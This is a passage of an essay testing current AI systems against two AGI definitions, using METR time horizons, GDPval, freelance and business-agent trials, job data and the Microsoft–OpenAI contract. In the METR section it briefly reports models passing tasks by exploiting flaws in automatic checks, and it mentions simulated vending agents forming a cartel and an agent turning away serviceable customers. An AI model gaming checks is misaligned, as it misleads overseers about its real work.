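The third problem is that some actions can't be repeated safely. An agent can rewrite a paragraph repeatedly without harm, but if it pays a bill, loses the confirmation and tries again, it may pay twice. In one test that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the real-world action in 53 percent of trials. In another, giving each request a unique label so that the receiving system could recognize repeats cut duplicates from 28 percent to 4 percent.

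### Are the errors independent?

The 36 percent figure also assumes that errors are independent. Wan and colleagues tested a case very close to the worked example. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9 percent of individual subtasks, so if errors were independent it would complete about 35 percent of 20-subtask chains. It completed 72.7 percent.

Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, so a model could skip or fail some of the others and still pass. Wan and colleagues also think success on the subtasks is correlated, because a model that copes with the early part of a simulated environment usually copes with the later part.

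Correlation can make a large difference. Suppose a system is 99.9 percent reliable at each step in half of its jobs and 90.1 percent reliable in the other half. It still averages 95 percent per step, but it completes 98 percent of the easy jobs and 12 percent of the hard ones, or 55 percent overall. An employer who knew which jobs were easy could give the system only those.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first mistake. If reliability falls this way, a system that starts at 95 percent per step could finish fewer than 36 percent of its 20-step jobs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline,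 not a confirmed law. It describes runs that either go fine or go badly off course, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

Recovery may therefore matter more than a small difference in accuracy. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each step has a 3 percent chance of introducing an error, and each later step has a 5 percent chance of turning an existing error into permanent failure. Without recovery, about 10 percent of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. The share rises to about 60 percent if the agent has a 25 percent chance of repairing an error at each step.

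They also had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. But it suggests that many of these agents had the information they needed and still failed.

### A group of narrow programs

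The 500 single-occupation programs described earlier meet the Charter definition if its plural "systems" can qualify jointly. Even if each program also beats most experts in its occupation, and together they cover most cognitive tasks, they fail Ngo's definition, because it requires "a system" to beat experts on most tasks and each program does so on only a few.

A developer could add a switchboard that sends each request to the right program. Users would see a single system, and Ngo's test measures only results, so the package might well pass. But many jobs would be harder to handle because they need several programs at once. Planning a hospital merger, for example, involves law, accounting and medicine, so the switchboard would have to divide the work, then detect and resolve conflicts between the answers. A switchboard that could do this reliably would have a good deal of general ability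 itself.

The package would also do badly at learning. Ngo's one-day tasks include becoming proficient with new software, and his one-month tasks include becoming proficient in new fields. But these are only some of the tasks on his list, so the package could fail them and still beat experts at most of the others.

### Famous proofs and failing businesses

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge worked with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude, and two organizations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day. Alpöge directed the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of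 some of the mathematics. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* calls such partnerships "centaur science", in which people and machines discover things that neither could alone.

Ten days after the proof, three leading models started 15 small businesses in a test by the company Andon Labs, and every business lost money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses and received $1,000 per business, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The averages below follow from the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

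| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra lost the least mainly because it spent little. It also read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so literally that it turned away customers it could have served. These results are weak evidence that the models are worse at business than people, because many human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours and the test had no human comparison group. However, Fable turned only 1.7 percent of advertising clicks into sales, while human-run businesses typically convert about 4 percent.

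AI models have had mixed results running simulated businesses. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average in a simulated vending business. But The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that most models went broke in a 500-day simulation of a software company, and that a simple set of fixed rules beat nearly all of them.

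Different models produced the proof and ran the businesses, but suppose a single system can do the mathematics and fails at business. Two tasks are too few to show how it performs on "most" tasks. If business is an isolated weakness, the system can still meet both definitions. If it fails because it makes poor decisions whenever nobody supervises it, it will fail at many other jobs too. It would then not be "highly autonomous" in any useful sense, though it could still beat most experts at short tasks. The proof doesn't show which explanation is right, because a mathematician chose the problem and guided the approach.

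### The verdicts

| System | Charter definition | Ngo's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser that never acts first | No: "highly autonomous" | Yes at one hour: no mention of autonomy |
| Cheap workers of middling quality | Yes: "outperform humans" | No: "most human experts" |
| Expert at desk work where most work is physical | No: "economically valuable work" | Yes: "cognitive tasks" |
| Expert at a hundred times the price | No if cost counts: "outperform" | Yes: no limit on the machine's cost |
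| Expert at each step that can't finish the job | No: "highly autonomous" and "work" | Yes at one hour, no at 20 hours: "given time t" |
| Group of narrow programs | Yes if they can qualify jointly: "systems" | No unless the group counts as one: "a system" |
| Solver of famous problems that runs a business badly | No if it can't work unsupervised: "highly autonomous" | Yes if business is one of few weaknesses: "most cognitive tasks" |

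### From expert performance to the Charter threshold

Ngo's definition doesn't imply the Charter's. The common belief that AI which outperforms experts will soon do most paid work could still be true, but it depends on several further assumptions.

Suppose a list contains 100 cognitive tasks and people earn money from only 40 of them. A system that beat experts at only the other 60 would meet Ngo's definition but not the Charter's, because it couldn't do any paid work. This is unlikely, because developers train their models for paid work and many skills are useful for both paid and unpaid tasks. But a system that beats experts at most tasks could still fail at one that most jobs require.

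The Charter also requires a system to work autonomously. Ngo's tasks require little autonomy when t is small but much more when t is large, since a system can't beat experts at month-long projects if it keeps stopping for instructions. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Companies may intervene because of the law or out of caution, so this doesn't show that the systems couldn't have continued.

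In a more direct test, Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop with $100,000 and three employees. After four months Luna was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent explains up to $30,000 of that, and new shops often lose money. But Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. A manager with no expertise could avoid that by checking the schedule before approving a day off.

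*Reliability over whole jobs* also depends on t. If experts get as long as the job takes, a system that beats them can do the job. With a smaller t, someone has to divide the work into parts, as Ngo suggests for projects longer than a year. A one-month AGI that completed each of 12 monthly parts correctly 95 percent of the time would complete the year's project correctly 54 percent of the time if nobody corrected its errors.

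Average performance can also hide unreliability. Wan and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every task. Each model completed 85 to 92 percent of the tasks at least once, but the share it completed all five times ranged from 42 to 86 percent. One success in five attempts is enough for a mathematician looking for a proof, but a company has to run its payroll correctly every time. Expert-level performance on average therefore doesn't establish this assumption, even for short tasks.

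*Acceptable cost* has to include the cost of checking the work. Suppose an expert charges $400 for a report, a system writes it for $4, and another expert charges $200 to check it. The total is $204, and would still be $200 if computing were free. Using AI to check AI would be cheaper, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that it can create false confidence when both have the same blind spots. Ngo expects computing to take a negligible share of the world's supply, but that isn't enough to show that the total cost will be acceptable. An acceptable total is most plausible where people can check results quickly or where a rare mistake does little harm.

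The last assumption is that robots can do enough physical work, or that desk work alone counts as most economically valuable work. This is automatically true if the definition is read to exclude physical work. Under the Charter's plain wording, it depends on the economy, and even perfect software would not meet the definition where desk work earns less than half of wages. A system that beat experts at robotics research might meet it by designing better robots, but people or machines would still have to build them and make them work outside the laboratory. Expert performance would then lead to Charter-level AI later, but would not itself be Charter-level AI.

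These assumptions are much easier to accept for a one-year AGI that is cheap to run than for a one-hour AGI. A one-year AGI can carry out long projects, so the main remaining doubts are about checking and physical work.

### From the Charter threshold to expert performance

AI can also meet the OpenAI Charter's definition without meeting the expert one. The cheap workers outperform typical employees but don't beat most experts, and the narrow programs can cover most work without forming one general system.

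Robots provide another counterexample. In an economy where physical work accounts for 60 percent of wages, robots that clean, cook, drive, dig and carry better than typical workers could meet the Charter definition. They would need to see well and plan their movements, but could do the work without knowing any law or chemistry. Robots without such knowledge would do worse than experts on most cognitive tasks.

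A limited version of the converse is more plausible. Ngo fixes the expert's time but lets the AI take as long as it likes. A middling AI that spends a week on a company's accounts will usually beat an excellent accountant who gets only an hour. If the task list is the same for every t, a single general system that can do most desk jobs will therefore be a t-AGI for some short t. The argument is weaker if each t has its own tasks, because extra time won't turn a mediocre chess move or diagnosis into an excellent one.

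The disagreement could also be brief. If machines improve from the level of a typical worker to that of a top expert within months, a general system that meets the Charter definition through desk work will soon meet Ngo's too. But if that improvement takes decades, employers could replace most office workers with machines long before those machines could beat most experts.

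## Test results: how current systems measure against each definition

No one has tested a real system against the whole of either definition, which would mean comparing it with people on a long list of cognitive tasks or across most of the economy. Among existing partial tests, METR's time horizons, which rate AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, come closest to measuring Ngo's t. The closest to the Charter definition are three tests of paid work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and AutomationBench.

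### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

METR first measures how long each task takes humans. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people finish in 1, 4 and 16 hours, the ordinary average is 7 hours and the geometric mean is 4.

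Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so METR often estimates how long they would take instead. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the longer tasks METR added in November 2026 also rely mostly on estimates.

The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50 percent horizon, one can write the curve as:

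P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The number β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR fits the curve to each model's successes and failures, then reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent.

A model can also pass by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the automatic check. METR looks for such runs and has people review them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

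### The latest estimates

Press reports differ on how long a task GPT-6 Astra can complete. One gave it time horizons of about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate and 70 minutes at 80 percent. The Information, as relayed by Faisal, reported that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

The longer figure is more plausible. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's own estimate of 12 hours is for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Faisal puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra.

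All of these numbers are rough. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR later warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results from a new suite in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also say in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

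### Why the 50 and 80 percent horizons differ so much

The figures of 12 hours and 70 minutes are a useful example even if they don't describe Astra. They correspond to a β of about 0.6, a very gentle slope. The table compares it with a steeper one.

| Success rate | Horizon when β is 0.6 | Horizon when β is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | About 70 minutes | 6 hours |
| 90% | About 18 minutes | 4 hours |
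| 99% | About 20 seconds | About 70 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Accumulating errors explain only part of the gap. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, according to the formula for chains of steps in the previous section. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80 percent horizon of nearly four hours, not 70 minutes.

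Most of the rest comes from differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Such a model reaches 80 percent success only at lengths so short that few tasks are the kind it always fails.

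This is more useful to an employer than a 50 percent chance of success on every task would be, because the employer may learn which tasks to delegate. But Metavert notes that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates as models have improved, so the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant.

### Why a 12-hour horizon does not make a 12-hour AGI

There is a reasonable case for treating a 50 percent horizon as Ngo's t. METR's human time for a task is roughly the time by which half of the successful experts have finished, so an expert given that long has, at best, about an even chance of finishing. A model has the same chance on tasks at its 50 percent horizon. On METR's tasks, then, the horizon is approximately the task length at which the model matches experts given that much time.

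A model can finish a task without doing it better than an expert. An automatic check passes any program that works, even one that nobody else can read or extend. METR found that AI performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. If a model and an expert both pass, but every software team that compares their programs prefers the expert's, the model gets full credit toward its time horizon but none toward Ngo's definition.

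Results also depend on which experts a system is compared with. METR likens its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know the field but not the project. In an earlier METR study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that gap held generally, work that takes a contractor 12 hours would take someone familiar with the code between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours.

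The biggest problem is that Ngo requires success on most cognitive tasks, and most cognitive tasks are not programming. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a model has a 12-hour horizon in software but a horizon a hundred times shorter in most other fields, its horizon in those fields is only about seven minutes, and it might count as a seven-minute AGI that is unusually good at programming.

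Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin notes, as METR itself acknowledges, that the AI never has to work with or compete against other agents, rarely has to manage a limited resource, and rarely faces serious consequences for a mistake. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The horizons are decent evidence that AI is getting better at longer work, but a poor guide to how long that work is in any particular job.

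### Work that a program can't grade

METR's update of November 2026 added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have improved at test design. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. The update has too few such tasks to show how AI does at judgment in general.

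Models are easier to train on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Training a model to choose good research questions is harder, because people may not know for years whether a choice was good. The results fit this explanation, and they make it risky to estimate performance on all cognitive tasks from the ones that are easy to grade.

Models also fell short in tests of ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None of the six, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

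AI companies have begun to publish how often their models succeed at tasks that staff assign them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam used this data to calculate 80 percent horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long.

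That gap is less damaging than it looks. METR expected experts in a particular field to be up to ten times faster than its human testers, which would leave only a three- to fourfold gap unexplained. The higher estimates also come from a rule of thumb that converts scores on a general capability index into time horizons, and the rule could be wrong for the newest models. Employees may also give AI vague or impossible tasks, although Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for this. Still, 16 minutes is far shorter than a work week, even though the work is AI research, where these companies have strong reason to make their models useful.

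One result in AI's favor comes from writing a new operating system, one of Ngo's one-month tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an engineer at Anthropic gave this job to Claude Fable 5.2, which coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days. They produced a prototype that starts up on a laptop and has windows, file storage and an installer. Ngo's definition doesn't limit the number of copies, so the method is allowed. But nobody compared the result with what an expert could write in a month, and a company chooses which demonstrations to publish.

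### Experts and AI on the same budget

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure closer to the idea of beating experts. It compares how much improvement people and AI each achieve on the same problem for the same money. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two are equal, with AI doing better below it and people doing better above it.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort involved. It concluded that each further 1 percent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

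Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

Whether an AI outperforms experts can depend on the budget. A model with a horizon of $3,300 beats them when each side has $1,000 to spend but loses when each has $10,000. Neither definition mentions a budget. The trial covers only one project, relies on a very uncertain estimate of human costs, and predates the strongest models of late 2026, so it is more useful as a method than as a measurement.

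### GDPval: single pieces of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience supplied tasks based on their real work. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

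GDPval compares models' work with that of professionals, which makes it a much closer test of the Charter's "outperform humans" than an exam with a pass mark. The 2025 GDPval paper found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their work. That December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals in about 71 percent of comparisons.

"Beat or tied" is a weaker standard than "outperform". If a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons with professionals, ties 31 and loses 29, it scores 71 percent but outperforms the professional in only 40 percent. It would satisfy a definition based on matching people, like Google's, but not the Charter's.

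Newer results are less useful for comparing models with people. OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Depending on the starting score, that gain could take a model from losing most comparisons with professionals to winning most of them, or leave it well short.

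The headline results in OpenAI's September launch post for GPT-6 Astra came from five tests, including ARC-AGI-3 and AutomationBench. They did not include GDPval, OpenAI's own test of the kind of work in its definition of AGI. The omission doesn't prove that Astra did badly, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that Astra scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's version of GDPval.

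Those are Elo points, a scale from chess that rates players by their results against each other. Under the usual formula, a model with a 45-point lead wins about 56 percent of the time, so Astra was only slightly worse. It may have scored lower because it did less work, taking 24 turns per task while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. These Elo scores only compare AI models with each other, so they don't measure whether any of them beats a professional.

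### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete a freelance project well enough that a paying client would accept the work. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the AI's files with those the client originally paid a professional to produce.

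The best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects when the index came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, by July 2026. Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 6.3 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5 at 16.1 percent. Anthropic has since released better versions of Fable, so these results probably understate what AI can do now.

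If "outperform" includes price, the cost of failed attempts also counts. Fable 5 had a limit of $150 per project, so 240 attempts would cost at most $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 acceptable results. The original projects cost $600 on average. Fable 5's actual cost per acceptable result was lower than $950 because most projects finished below the limit, but a buyer would also have to pay someone to find the 38 acceptable results among the 240.

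That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 percent, while human judges had given it 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that should have produced the picture was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI models are still poor at operating 3D software. Anyone testing a machine across hundreds of occupations will be tempted to grade automatically, and this result suggests that the scores could be nearly three times too high.

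The index's results are also hard to fit to Ngo's scale, because success did not fall as projects got longer. The models still failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a game while it runs, but they took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. METR fits its curve on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, which holds reasonably well for software but not for this mix of work. A single value of t would therefore poorly summarize what these models can do for a freelance client.

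### AutomationBench: business workflows

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company that sells software for connecting business applications. It tests whether a model can carry out a business process with several steps, not just answer a question about it. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent, Business Standard reported. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 53.9 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 51.4 percent, according to Hindustan Times.

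The result depends on how the tester sets up the test. Astra scored 69 percent on Artificial Analysis's own version, 28 points higher than on the original. That increase is more than twice the difference between Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on the original.

AutomationBench tests autonomy, so it is relevant to the Charter's "highly autonomous" criterion, but its scores don't include a human comparison. A score of 53.9 percent would be poor if office workers would get 95 percent, but better than theirs if confusing instructions limited them to 50 percent. Scores of 41.4 or 53.9 percent also don't measure the share of all business work that models can do, because the workflows weren't chosen to represent the economy.

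### Why good scores on tasks and poor scores on projects can both be right

A 2025 model matched professionals on 71 percent of GDPval's tasks, but a stronger 2026 model completed only 15.8 percent of freelance projects. One explanation for the gap is that errors add up, as in the 20-step job. If a system matches a professional on 70 percent of single pieces of work and a project needs five of them, all five will be good enough only 17 percent of the time, assuming independent errors.

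The same effect appears in tests with many requirements. On GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31 percent of attempts. Its score would presumably be much higher if each criterion earned separate credit. Both ways of counting are valid, because partial success helps a person who will finish the document anyway but not a client who wants to send it straight to a court.

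Longer projects on the Remote Labor Index don't fail more often, so this can't be the whole explanation. The type of work matters at least as much. Much of the index consists of 3D models, animation and sound, which require an AI system to operate specialized programs and notice visual or audible flaws. GDPval covers many occupations that produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations, and language models are better at those.

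The two tests also use different standards. GDPval judges decide which of two pieces of work is better, while Remote Labor Index judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The better of two pieces can still be unusable, and a professional's own work might not satisfy every client, so an AI could match the professional on GDPval without meeting the Remote Labor Index standard.

Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both, and a third test, APEX-Agents, in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to correlate with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even very high scores would not imply that AI could take over a whole digital profession. For example, an AI given a written brief does not have to find the client or agree with them on what they want.

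### What the job market shows

If machines were already doing most paid work, the effect should be visible in employment figures. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*. The report attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and named AI as a possible cause.

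The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumed growth trend, because most of those jobs were never created. Suppose a country has 50 million white-collar jobs. After three years, it would have 53.1 million with 2 percent annual growth and 51.5 million with 1 percent. Changing the assumed growth rate by one percentage point therefore changes the number of missing jobs by about 1.5 million.

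The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for the whole decline. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and, by METR's measure, could manage software tasks that take people about four minutes. Firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates had risen sharply, both of which would reduce hiring even without AI. AI is a more plausible cause of weak hiring in 2025 and 2026, when agents could do much longer tasks. Some employers may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, which would reduce employment before AI could actually do it.

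Even if AI caused the entire gap of 1.5 million jobs, that is only about 1 percent of US jobs. This is strong evidence that AI has not replaced people at most work, but much weaker evidence about what AI could do, because firms take years to reorganize and the best models of late 2026 had been available for only weeks.

### Are current systems AGI?

The verdicts below apply to the best public models of late 2026. "Most" means more than half unless the table gives another figure.

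| Definition | Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (Ngo) | Tasks of up to a few minutes | Met |
| Expert (Ngo) | One-hour tasks | Undetermined, probably met |
| Expert (Ngo) | One-day tasks | Undetermined |
| Expert (Ngo) | One-month tasks or longer | Not met |
| Expert (Ngo) | One-hour tasks, but beating 90 percent of experts on 90 percent of tasks | Not met |
| Charter | All paid work, including physical work | Not met |
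| Charter | Whole jobs at a desk | Not met |
| Charter | Separate desk tasks, with no requirement of autonomy | Probably met |
| Charter | Work that AI has actually taken over | Not met |

In 2023, Ngo thought models were already close to one-minute AGI, and they have improved a lot since. An expert who has a minute to look something up, explain it or write a few lines of code will usually lose to a current model. Some short tasks that involve sound or fast-moving images are still difficult for AI, but Ngo's definition requires success on most tasks, not all.

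Whether current models count as one-hour AGIs depends on which tasks are on the list. Models beat most experts at one-hour programming problems and at least come close at many written tasks in law, medicine and finance. If such work makes up more than half of the list, current models are one-hour AGIs, but nobody has drawn up the list or tested a model on it. Current models more clearly fail the stricter version with 90 percent thresholds, because it requires doing well at nearly everything, including the visual and audio work at which they are weakest.

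Evidence on one-day tasks conflicts. METR's time horizons suggest that AI systems succeed at such tasks in software, but its human testers were new to the projects, and data from inside AI companies suggests much shorter horizons on real research. Ngo's one-month tasks include founding a startup and supervising large projects. Building an operating system in eight days is impressive, but AI agents have lost money running small businesses, and the models METR tested could not design an evaluation its researchers would use. One success in software doesn't show that a system beats experts at more than half of all month-long tasks.

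The plain wording of the OpenAI Charter's definition includes physical work, where robots are far behind people. On RoboDojo, which simulates a robot with two arms, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 percent. Those are good results for general models, but controlling two simulated arms is much easier than working on a hospital ward or a building site. To meet the definition despite this gap, current AI would have to outperform people at almost all desk work.

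Leaving out physical work doesn't change the conclusion if "work" means jobs. Fable 5 failed on more than four-fifths of the freelance projects, and none of the six models Epoch tested met the standard of Epoch's employees. These tests are small and don't represent all office jobs, so they don't measure the share of jobs that AI could do. But an AI that already outperformed people at most desk jobs without supervision should have done much better on both.

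By the end of 2025, models had matched professionals on most GDPval tasks, and current models are stronger. If a tie counts as success, these results support the claim that models meet the Charter's definition when it is read as covering separate tasks. Brockman's belief that OpenAI has reached AGI is easiest to defend on this reading, but it ignores the definition's other requirement, that AGI be "highly autonomous". In GDPval, a person chooses each task, writes the instructions and collects the files before the model starts.

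## Who decides that AGI has been reached: contracts, laws and company claims

Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but his statement had no effect on the company's contracts. Before April 2026, a formal declaration of AGI could have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The two companies had tied their partnership to AGI since 2019 and changed the terms several times, so it is a good test of what happens to a definition when money depends on it.

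### A license for everything before AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power and would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to help cover the cost. The license would not extend to AGI.

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The Charter's definition is the same, but in the plural. The singular removes one ambiguity, because 500 programs that each do one occupation could not meet the contract's definition together. But the definition still doesn't specify a unit for measuring "most" work or how skilled the humans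 must be.

OpenAI dealt with the vagueness of its AGI definition by giving the decision to its board. In a description of its structure quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI wrote that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that the commercial terms with Microsoft applied only to technology from before that point. A board can apply a vague definition, but this one had incentives unrelated to what the system could do. By declaring AGI, it could take the new system out of Microsoft's license. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money, which gave the board a reason to avoid a declaration that would anger Microsoft.

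### A price on AGI

In 2023 the companies reportedly added a profit threshold. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI gave to investors. Under the reported terms, AGI would be reached only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" its earliest investors could receive, or about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the older wording, which would mean a system had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate those profits.

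Profit is easier to audit than "most economically valuable work", but it measures something different. Suppose three companies each build a machine that can do every job in the economy. Competition forces prices down to little more than the cost of computing, and each company earns $2 billion a year. Each would need 50 years to earn $100 billion, even though its machine met the Charter definition on the first day. A company with no competitors could earn $100 billion in a few years from a much less capable machine.

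If the contract also required AGI to outperform humans, a machine that passed only the profit test wouldn't have counted. The profit test could then only make AGI harder to reach, which helped Microsoft by making its license last longer. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

The threshold was also imprecise. The reported wording required the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would have had to forecast them, and the press reports mention no deadline. If any length of time counted, an ordinary software company making $5 billion a year in profit could pass the test, because its profits would total $100 billion after 20 years.

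### The panel nobody named

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would no longer have the final say on whether AGI had been reached. An "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration OpenAI made. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. In a joint podcast, Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear that they didn't share a definition. The Decoder also noted that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the deal.

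The expert panel reduced the conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer end any of Microsoft's rights on its own. But under the published terms, the panel would verify AGI only after OpenAI had declared it, so OpenAI could prevent a review by not making a declaration.

Independent experts can't make up for a missing definition either. Suppose three of five panelists think "work" means desk tasks, and the other two think it means whole jobs, including physical ones. They could agree about every test result and still vote three to two that a system was AGI, and replacing one of the three with someone who held the other view would reverse the decision.

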